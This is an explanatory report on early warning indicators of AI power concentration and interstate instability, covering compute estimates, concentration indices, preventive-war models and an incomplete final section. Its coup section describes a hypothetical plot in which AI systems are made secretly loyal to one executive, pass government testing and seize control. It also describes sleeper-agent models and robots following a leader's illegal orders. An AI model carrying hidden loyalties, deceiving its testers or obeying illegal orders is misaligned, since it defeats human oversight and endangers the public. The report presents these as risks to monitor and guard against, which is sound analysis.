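# Early Warning Indicators of AI Capability Concentration and Geopolitical Instability

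## What would count as a warning signal of AI concentration or instability?

Researchers and governments track early warning indicators, such as chip purchases, model releases, shareholdings and export bans, to notice AI capability concentration or geopolitical instability while they can still respond. Capability concentration means that a few companies, states or people hold or control a growing share of the most advanced AI capability. Geopolitical instability means a higher chance of armed conflict, sabotage or coercive crisis between states. Concentration and instability can each increase without the other.

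Warning indicators were in use long before anyone applied them to AI. The Steady State's *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis* recounts how American intelligence agencies drew up long lists of signs of Soviet war preparation after being surprised by the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Economists later built similar systems for currency and banking crises. Both groups could study past wars or crashes, but people watching AI have no earlier AI-driven seizure of power to study. Definitions therefore matter more than usual, because observers cannot recognise signs of an event until they have settled what it would look like.

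### Compute, frontier developers and open-weight models

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to build and run AI systems. Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research group Epoch AI, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the task.

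A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX bought). All five belong to American companies. Whether a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek also counts depends on how broadly "near" is defined, so any count of leading companies depends on that definition too.

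An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can download and run it. Such models work against concentration because their developers cannot take back downloaded copies. How strongly they do so depends on their quality. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, 12 points below the leader's score of 58. Its weights were not yet public, so the gap between the leader and the best model that anyone could download was wider.

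### Owning chips, using them, leading in models, and being in control

People who call a company "ahead in AI" may mean that it owns the most chips, uses the most chips (whoever owns them), or has the best models. Who controls the company, and so decides how to use its chips and models, is a separate question.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows that a company can rent computing capacity from a competitor and still have better models than that competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, whose AI division makes competing models. Six months later Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* listed Anthropic's newest model as first of 74.

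Ownership statistics are misleading in this case. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the company that rents them out, so Anthropic barely appears in its ownership data. In Epoch's separate estimates of use, Anthropic ranked third of the five developers at the end of 2025, before the Colossus lease, with roughly twice SpaceXAI's compute. Ownership figures can also overstate a company's strength by including idle chips. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), SpaceX had chips to spare because its chatbot, Grok, never attracted enough users to need them.

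A company that rents compute runs the risk that the owner will refuse to renew. When an owner uses its control of a bottleneck to shut out rivals, economists call it foreclosure. The risk is smaller if the renter has other suppliers. Anthropic has large agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it is less dependent on any one of them. But Google is a direct competitor and, by Epoch AI's estimate, held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025.

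A government can also control access to AI models it did not build. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using that model and another, Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reported that Anthropic switched both off worldwide rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

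### Concentration among companies, among states and among people

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. Ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a single monopolist gives 100² = 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

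Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI supply chain. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150, equivalent to a market of nearly nine equal firms, and cloud computing scored 1,410. Leading-edge lithography, the printing of the finest circuits onto chips, scored the full 10,000 because one company makes all the machines. Whether AI is concentrated therefore depends first on the layer. The low score for model use can also mislead, because it reflects who serves the most customers and would miss a developer that kept its best model to itself.

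Concentration looks different when measured by state rather than by company. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal put the American share of the world's AI chip-cluster performance at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%. Those two shares alone give an HHI of 5,850. The figures are now old and measure something slightly different from Akimitsu's cloud figure, but the results differ mainly because measuring by state counts competing companies in the same country as one. A new American rival to OpenAI would lower concentration among companies and could raise it among states.

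Concentration of power within one company or government is the hardest to see from outside. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and company heads have needed boards and executives. These people can refuse an order or remove the leader. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses the term "unitary leadership" for what might follow if AI systems loyal to one person took over their work. That change would not immediately affect a company's market share or chip count, so an observer would need to know who holds the votes, who can dismiss whom, and whose instructions the models follow.

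### When does concentration become extreme?

A high HHI is not in itself a harm. Akimitsu repeats economists' caution that a firm's share may rise because the firm is better than its rivals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone predicting permanent disempowerment must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

Stead and Hobbs build both requirements into their definition. They define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. Extreme AI-driven power concentration then has three parts:

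- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe.
- The group uses that power to disempower most people severely.
- The arrangement becomes entrenched, so that it sustains itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or undo it.

A clear case is a president whose AI systems run the army, the police and the tax office, and who then permanently cancels elections. This case meets all three parts, and any observer could see that. The lithography monopoly fails the second part despite its perfect score.

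Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a much harder case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In it, elections continue, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy, decide what gets investment and shape what everyone else reads and believes. This probably counts as severe disempowerment under Stead and Hobbs's definition, which concerns the ability to secure outcomes, although one could argue that the voters have lost nothing they care about. What matters is whether the voters would get their way if they wanted something the oligarchs opposed. Contented voters never test this, so an observer has nothing to record.

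This shifts monitoring toward the acquisition of power, since disempowerment and entrenchment may become visible only when it is too late to act. Stead and Hobbs list several routes to power, including uneven access to advanced models, uneven access to hardware, and the combination of AI with some other strength, such as a government's security apparatus. They also distinguish between leads that build up gradually, leads that widen fast if AI begins to improve AI, and leads that change hands at once when someone hacks or seizes a system. Quarterly chip data could reveal a gradual lead, but not an impending theft.

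### Instability is a probability

If the chance of war between two states in a given year rises from 1% to 4%, the risk has quadrupled, but there is still a 96% chance of no war. Whether or not war breaks out that year, the outcome can't show whether a warning about the increased risk was justified. Judging how reliable such warnings are requires comparing many of them with what happened.

Tense language is a poor proxy for that probability. Leaders make threats to please voters or gain something in a negotiation, often without moving any troops. An attacker who wants surprise has reason to sound calm. Japanese diplomats were still negotiating in Washington in December 1941 while the fleet sailed for Pearl Harbor. Hostile words can mislead in business too. Axios noted that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, publicly called Anthropic "misanthropic" in February 2026 and leased it a data centre in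 May. Language can still be evidence, but only if it has tended to change before conflicts and not just during arguments.

### From indicator to outcome

An indicator is something observable that people track because it tends to change when a condition of interest changes. One example is the share of the world's AI compute owned by the five largest hyperscalers, companies such as Google and Microsoft with very large fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that this share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An indicator can also be a composite index, a single number made by scaling, weighting and combining several others. For example, the Artificial Analysis score that ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first combines nine tests.

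An indicator reading becomes a warning signal when it passes a threshold set in advance and so triggers a review. If the threshold were 75%, for example, a reading of 71% would not require anyone to act. A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, such as a 20% chance that one company will own half the world's AI compute by the end of 2030. The measured outcome is what the data show when that date arrives.

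Economists have used both signals and forecasts to warn of financial crises. In the signals approach, as *A systematic review of early warning systems in finance* (2023) describes it, researchers compare how each variable behaved separately before past crises and in quiet times, then treat a reading above a certain level as a warning. Other models estimate the probability of a crisis from several variables together. *Are Crises Predictable?* (2020) says the signals approach is easier for policymakers without statistical training, but also cites comparisons in which a probability model predicted currency and banking crises better. People monitoring AI who want to copy either method lack the past crises needed to set a threshold. The 75% figure above is a guess, and for now any real threshold would depend largely on a judgement about how many false alarms people will tolerate.

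It is better to set the threshold for a warning before a crisis than to argue about it during one. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting of military planners who spent more than 90 minutes trying to agree on what an unambiguous warning of war would be. They ended no closer to agreement and, if anything, more attached to their separate views.

### Leading and lagging indicators

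A leading indicator changes before the event of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. For example, housing starts tend to fall before a recession, while unemployment often keeps rising after it ends. The time between a warning signal and the event is called the lead time, and a warning is useful only if the lead time is long enough to act on it.

The same indicator can lead one event and lag another. In AI, the contract for compute usually comes early. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom for 5 gigawatts of capacity was public by May 2026, but the capacity only begins to arrive in 2027. Installing the chips can then take weeks or months. Training, release and test scores follow, and much of the revenue comes later still. A top test score is therefore a late sign that a developer has gathered a great deal of compute, but a fairly early sign that it may come to dominate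 the market. Indicators from earlier in the sequence give more warning but are less certain, because companies can delay or cancel contracts.

Publication delays also shorten the lead time. On 9 September 2026, Epoch AI released its estimates of who was using compute in December 2025. If such a figure preceded a dangerous shift by six months, the public would see the figure about three months after the shift.

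## Why might concentrated AI capability lead to conflict or a seizure of power?

Choosing what to monitor requires a theory of how concentrated AI capability could lead to war or a seizure of power. For example, a jump in one country's share of the world's AI chips is alarming if wars tend to start when power shifts quickly, but much less so if armies and economies take decades to make use of AI. Because there has been no AI-driven war or coup to study, the evidence comes from older history, mathematical models and checking whether each step in a theory follows from the one before.

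### Why a weakening state might attack

War destroys wealth as well as lives, so two states that could foresee a war's outcome would both do better to agree to that outcome without fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise its rival that it won't exploit its strength later, and the rival would like to accept. But no court can enforce such a promise, and both know that the stronger state will gain by breaking it. The weakening state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning, which political scientists call preventive war.

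Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. In his model two states divide a stream of benefits, such as the income from a territory, worth 1 each year. Both value next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's, which makes the whole stream worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today. State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. M₁(t) is the value, over all the years to come, of what state 1 could secure by fighting in year t, and M₂(t) is the same for state 2. War follows if:

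δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much state 1's fighting power grows in a year, and the right side measures what the two states would together save by not fighting. When the growth is larger than the saving, state 2 prefers war to even the best offer it could trust.

Suppose war destroys a fifth of everything, the winner takes the rest, and δ is 0.9, so B is 10. State 1's chance of winning is 30% this year and 70% from next year on. If they fight now, state 1 can expect 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 and state 2 can expect 5.6. If they fight next year, state 1 can expect 5.6. The left side is then 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2, so state 2 attacks now. Under peace, state 2 could get at most all of this year's benefits, worth 1, and 4.4 from next year on, because state 1 could then take the other 5.6 by force. Peace is therefore worth at most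 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 to state 2, less than the 5.6 it can expect from war.

If the same shift takes four years, at ten points a year, state 1 can buy peace by giving up all the benefits while it catches up, which makes peace worth as much as 6.3 to state 2. A large gap that never changes gives no reason for war.

| State 1's chance of winning | Growth in its fighting power | Saved by not fighting | Result |
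|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 30% to 70% in one year | 2.64 | 2 | War |
| Rises from 30% to 70% over four years | At most 0.48 a year | 2 | Peace |
| Stays at 90% | −0.72 | 2 | Peace |

How quickly power can shift without causing war depends on how far ahead leaders look. If δ were 0.99, state 2 would attack even in the four-year case, because four years of concessions would matter little compared with the long future that follows. Powell's condition, applied one year at a time, would not predict this attack, because the condition is sufficient for war in the model but not necessary.

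For very patient states facing a single jump, the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the jump in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works the same way, because a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike, which shifts the odds just as growth in the rival's economy would. The condition also applies to bargaining over things that are themselves sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights and probably advanced chips. But a single chip sale would rarely change a state's chance of winning a war by 25 points, and in the model small concessions with small effects don't lead to fighting.

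In Powell's model, war happens even though each state knows everything about the other. He thinks the model fits Britain in 1939 better than the idea that wars start from uncertainty. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for years and kept making concessions. It went to war as it became more confident that he wanted things it would not grant. So a state that learns more about a rival's AI programme could become more inclined to attack.

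Some historical cases also don't fit these models. The models predict that rising states will behave peacefully because they have reason to wait, yet Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war. On AI, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues that preventive war is unlikely, but more likely to come from a state protecting a monopoly on advanced AI than from a state trying to stop a rival from gaining one. Monitoring only the state that is falling behind could therefore miss the more likely attacker.

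### Could AI shift power that quickly?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people can. Some writers expect that the first state to build AGI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could indefinitely secure whatever outcomes it preferred.

Fearon himself doubts this for nuclear powers. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would require thousands of steps to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The other side could add decoys, hide submarines or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. North Korea has about 7% of the American population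 and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

In Powell's terms, Fearon's argument implies that the odds of victory would jump only slightly and that war would be very destructive. If war would destroy half of what the two sides are fighting over, even a jump from certain defeat to certain victory would not make it worthwhile. That seems a strong reason to doubt that an AI lead would cause an all-out attack on a nuclear power, but it is a weaker reason to expect calm. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, and that efforts to protect nuclear forces from AI could set off dangerous arms races.

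Sabotage also destroys much less than war. If fighting destroyed only 2% of the total, a shift in power of slightly more than two percentage points would be enough to cause it. The comparison is loose, because a war in Powell's model settles the dispute for good, while the owner of a wrecked data centre can rebuild it. Still, cyberattacks and sabotage would probably come before any open war over AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes threatening sabotage as a deterrent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game between the United States and China. Cooperation gave the highest economic growth, but each side did best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other did. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike made things worse. Cooperation became possible when Root included dangers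 that both countries shared, such as AI escaping human control.

Leaders act on what they believe AI will do, which may be quite different from what it can do, as Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, stresses in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A government that feared a disarming first strike could attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Mueller adds that China's leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work, copy it, and rely on putting it to use faster, rather than try to stop American AI. In that case, an attack on American laboratories would be self-defeating, and the warning sign would be more espionage.

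Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could make a believable promise not to use advanced AI to threaten other countries' survival. They find two obstacles. The gains from breaking the promise could be larger than any penalty agreed beforehand, so even an aggressive government would be willing to behave well until it had the advantage. Leaders and their aims also change, so one president's sincerity is weak evidence of what the next will do. But to see a reason to attack first, a rival would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use it to destroy other states. If the rival's leaders gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, they would put the danger at one in eight. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

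### How AI could make a coup easier

Powell (2004) found that the same inability to rely on promises is behind some coups and civil wars. People who can seize power now, but expect to lose that ability, can't trust what others promise them for later. AI might also directly make coups easier by reducing the number of people whose help a plotter needs.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this possibility in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They are writing about AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like weapons design, planning and hacking. A plot by the head of an AI company might go like this:

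1. AI becomes good enough to do the company's own research, and the chief executive replaces most of the researchers with AI systems that follow instructions. Few people are left who could notice or object to what the company is building.
2. The chief executive orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into its successor.
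3. Governments and armies test the resulting systems, find nothing wrong and start using them.
4. Once enough weapons are under the control of these systems, they carry out a coup.

A head of state might not need secrecy to seize power. In another of their examples, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. When the two conflict, some robots follow the head of state's illegal orders.

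Exclusive access to the most capable models makes both plots easier. Executives or officials could keep these models for themselves, citing security, and use them to plan, to hack into weapons or to hide loyalties from less capable testers. They might not need to control a whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

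Researchers have so far shown only that hidden loyalties are possible in principle, by building "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular cue appears. No one knows whether a much more elaborate loyalty could survive years of inspection by several independent teams. A coup that relied on hidden loyalties would also depend on armies giving AI systems control of weapons without keeping enough people in the chain of command. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that competition between states could push armies into doing so hastily. If they are right, rising international tension would also raise the risk of a coup.

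They consider the danger much greater if one project is far ahead of all the others, since nobody else would then have models good enough to check its work. The measured gap between leading models therefore matters politically as well as commercially. A national project that merged all the leading developers would also look risky, even if its purpose were safety. Their proposed safeguards include sharing the best models with several independent groups, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and never letting one person direct enough military systems to stage a coup. Outsiders could check some of these safeguards from contracts and published rules, but would find it much harder to learn who inside a company can use an unreleased model.

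### How power could concentrate without a coup

In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar also describes a slower process. Big undertakings need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Governments also depend on their citizens for work and taxes, which gives rulers a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but the economy could change so much between them that voters would always be responding to decisions made long before.

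She illustrates this with an invented American company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI learns to do AI research as well as people can, and rivals, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a council, on which Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with a competitor, but he gives up when the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, forecast collapse if he does. By 2035 Apex and its partner could seize control openly, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most of the council's proposals and filter most of what other people learn about them.

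This scenario requires a long chain of events, all of which have to happen. Hadshar lists several ways the chain could break. The jump in AI's research ability might fizzle out, rivals might catch up, and competition might keep excellent models available to ordinary people. AI could also help citizens express their preferences more directly. But the process could happen without anyone planning it, and no single step would look like an emergency.

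Concentrated AI capability would also make a concentration of power harder to notice. If a few companies' models wrote the news summaries and government briefings, people would learn about the concentration of power through products of the companies that benefit from it. Figures from many separate sources, such as tax receipts and the share of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, would be more trustworthy.

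### Reasons to think a lead may not last or matter

All these routes become less likely if a lead in AI is temporary. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two views of whether a lead lasts. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the early advantage is gone. In the other, the leader stays ahead by using its advantage to limit its rivals' ability to compete at all. A growing lead in model quality would fit both views for a while, so it is more useful to track whether the leader's advantage makes it harder for others to get chips, staff and customers.

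In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous because it drives an all-out race. They reject it as a basis for American policy. Their alternative borrows from the Cold War, when each superpower made sure its forces could survive an attack, which gave the other less reason to launch one. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-based weapons, whoever built AGI first. It would not try to win the race or slow it down.

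In Powell's model this reduces Δ, because a state that can withstand its rival's lead loses less when the rival moves ahead. It would do less to prevent coups, because spare data centres and better air defences don't protect against the people who run them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question how quickly AI can change society. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving fast, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work, which takes time. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. The three researchers also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents produce research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. An earlier essay by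 two of the three, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which also changed a great deal without acting on their own.

If they are right, the case for preventive war is much weaker. An army that gets a brilliant drone design still has to build factories, train people and rewrite its plans, so the shift in power would look more like the four-year example than the one-year one. Hadshar's slower process would also give institutions more time to respond.

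Kapoor and colleagues' argument has less force against a plot inside an AI company. The first steps of such a plot require only the company to change, and an AI developer is likely to adopt its own models faster than anyone else. The later steps depend on armies, which are usually slow to change. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, which would prevent exclusive access. That may be optimistic, given the government order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June.

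These accounts imply different things to watch. Some observations would make one account much more believable than another, though no single observation would settle which is right.

| Account | What observers would probably see first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment problem | A fast-growing lead in military uses of AI, rivals' officials treating delay as dangerous, and sabotage before any open attack | Large, rapid shifts in power that repeatedly pass without sabotage or attack |
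| AI-enabled coup | One developer pulling far ahead and keeping its best models for a few people, or an army buying AI that obeys one leader | Several developers staying level, with outside auditors who reliably find hidden loyalties |
| Concentration without a coup | AI companies paying a rising share of taxes, workers' share of income falling, and officials relying on those companies' models for advice | Governments continuing to tax, regulate and break up AI companies against their wishes |
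| Leads that rivals can ride out | Followers catching up within months, and AI services recovering quickly from attacks | A leader whose advantage keeps growing despite heavy investment by its rivals |
| Adoption sets the pace | Long delays between better models and changes in military strength or economic output | Armies and large companies reorganising around new models within months |

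## Who holds the computing power, and how well can outsiders tell?

Most of these accounts depend on whether one developer or country is extending its lead over the rest. Outsiders can probably measure compute better than any other part of such a lead. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, most of them report their sales to investors, and the chips run in data centers that can use as much electricity as a city.

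Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which estimates how many chips each designer has sold, then who owns them, then who uses them. Each estimate builds on the previous one and adds assumptions, so the figures on use are the least certain. They are also the most important for judging who could train the next leading model.

### Counting the chips sold

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips but rarely says how many. Epoch AI estimates the number by splitting Nvidia's reported data-centre computing revenue among chip models, based on executives' remarks to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated price. The prices come from press reports, analysts and occasional comments by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, which works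 out to an average of $25,000 a chip.

Huang's figures can also be used to check Epoch's model. The model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, compared with Huang's 4 million, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips, compared with his 3 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so if Huang's round numbers are right, the model's total was too low by nearly 0.9 million H100e.

Counting Google's own chips, called TPUs, requires a different approach because Google doesn't publish how many it has. Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their production, earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom chips, mostly Google's. Epoch estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the parts. If a chip costs Broadcom $1,000 to make and its margin is 60%, Google pays $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. For the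 TPUv7, this method gives about $12,000, while outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

Amazon gave outsiders a rare chance to check a published estimate of its chip count. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based mainly on the size of the data centres thought to hold them. A month later Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8.

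Chinese production is even harder to estimate. Epoch had to reconcile a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 for Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips with a figure of about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China.

Epoch AI gives many of its estimates as a median with a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. In Epoch's *AI chip sales*, the upper end of most of these intervals is about twice the lower end.

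### From chips sold to owners

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. To work out who bought the Nvidia chips among them, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. But Nvidia describes these customers differently from quarter to quarter, sometimes as "large cloud service providers", which seems to exclude Meta, and sometimes as "hyperscalers", which seems to include it.

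Epoch then uses analysts' estimates to help divide the total among companies. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre sales to Microsoft and about 9% each to Amazon and Google. Epoch checks these shares against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. It raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% because the lower figure would have meant that Nvidia chips took up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom.

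The remaining chips are easier to assign. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. It puts Huawei's chips, and those that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, under "China", which means Chinese companies and not the Chinese government. Smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and everyone else fall under "Other". Epoch AI uses "ownership" loosely, since outside investors own part of some data centres and lenders hold others as collateral.

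Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns far more AI computing power than any other company, equivalent to about 5 million H100 chips, or a quarter of the world's total. The five largest hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) together hold 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

An earlier, lower version of that estimate, in Epoch AI's newsletter, gave the five companies about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60%. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time under "Other", inflating the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Removing the duplicates would raise a share of 67% or 68% to 71%, so the correction probably explains most of the difference. It may not explain all of it, because the launch announcement on 6 April already gave a figure of over 70%.

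The rise since early 2024 is about the same in both versions, so the trend seems more reliable than the level. Correcting the spreadsheet could by itself have triggered a warning set at 70%. The error was about as large as the total official holdings of Chinese companies.

### From owners to users

Ownership figures are little help in judging how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic have, because both rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate method for each of the five developers, because each discloses different information.

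| Developer | Median use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own figure of 1.9 gigawatts of capacity | Which chips that power was running |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Estimates of all Google's chips | How much Google gives to DeepMind |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo giving Anthropic 1.4 gigawatts | A rival made the estimate |
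| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Estimates of all Meta's chips | How many chips choose adverts and posts instead |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and satellite images | How much of its newest site was running |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported. Epoch converts the company's gigawatts into a chip count by assuming its fleet grew with the same mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A second method starts from the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the first result. For the end of 2024, however, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, so the close match a year later may be partly luck.

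Epoch estimates Anthropic's capacity at 1.19 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by multiplying about 1,377 megawatts by 865 H100e per megawatt. The OpenAI memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported spending on cloud computing was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Both could be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

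The DeepMind estimate starts with the roughly 4.98 million H100e that Google owned. Epoch assumes that 69% of these, or 3.42 million, were installed and running, and allocates 46% of those, or 1.58 million, to DeepMind. Google has said that about half its AI compute serves its cloud business, but estimating DeepMind's share of each half takes a lot of guesswork, and Epoch calls its equivalent split for Meta "vibe-sy".

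Chips also take time to install. The cloud company CoreWeave once reported about three months between delivery and first revenue, though it later cut this to weeks. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would have been running by then with a delay of one quarter, and 12 million with a delay of two.

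Even a perfect estimate for December 2025 would now be badly out of date. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and if it tripled again in 2026, two-thirds of today's compute is newer than the latest usage figures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier.

### Is compute concentrated?

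The usage medians add up to 6,127,000 H100e. If these five developers were the whole market, OpenAI would have 28.4% of it, Google DeepMind 25.8%, Anthropic 19.4%, Meta 16.3% and SpaceXAI 10.0%. The HHI is then:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

That is above the official American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. But the five developers probably used less than half of the world's compute. Measured against 16 million running H100e, their shares fall to 10.9%, 9.9%, 7.4%, 6.2% and 3.8%:

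10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

If none of the other users is larger than SpaceXAI, they add at most about 240 to this, so the full index lies between 325 and 565. If the world total were 12 million instead of 16 million, the five developers alone would contribute about 580.

Measured concentration also depends on whether computing power is grouped by the chips' owners or by the countries where the chips are located. Google's quarter of the world's compute adds 625 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of percentage shares. The other four hyperscalers hold 46% between them, so the five together contribute at least about 1,150, the total if those four have equal shares.

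| What is counted | Contribution to the HHI |
|---|---|
| Five developers, as shares of their combined use | About 2,200 |
| The same five, as shares of all running compute | About 325 |
| Five largest hyperscalers, as shares of all compute sold | At least 1,150 |
| United States and China, as shares of compute by location | About 5,300 |

The choice of market can change the trend in concentration as well as its level. Epoch's estimates give an HHI of about 2,200 among the five developers at the end of both 2024 and 2025. Over that year, the share they used of all compute sold to date rose from about 22% to 31%, which doubled their contribution to the worldwide index from roughly 105 to 210. The medians therefore suggest that the group's share grew without compute becoming more concentrated within the group, though the 2024 figures have wide intervals.

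The comparison among rivals seems more relevant to the risk that a single developer will build a decisive model first, because chips used to recommend videos don't help anyone catch up. But that index is sensitive to who counts as a rival. Adding two more developers of SpaceXAI's size would lower it to about 1,680, below the official threshold. Who owns the compute matters more for the risk that companies will be cut off from it.

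### Did OpenAI really have the most?

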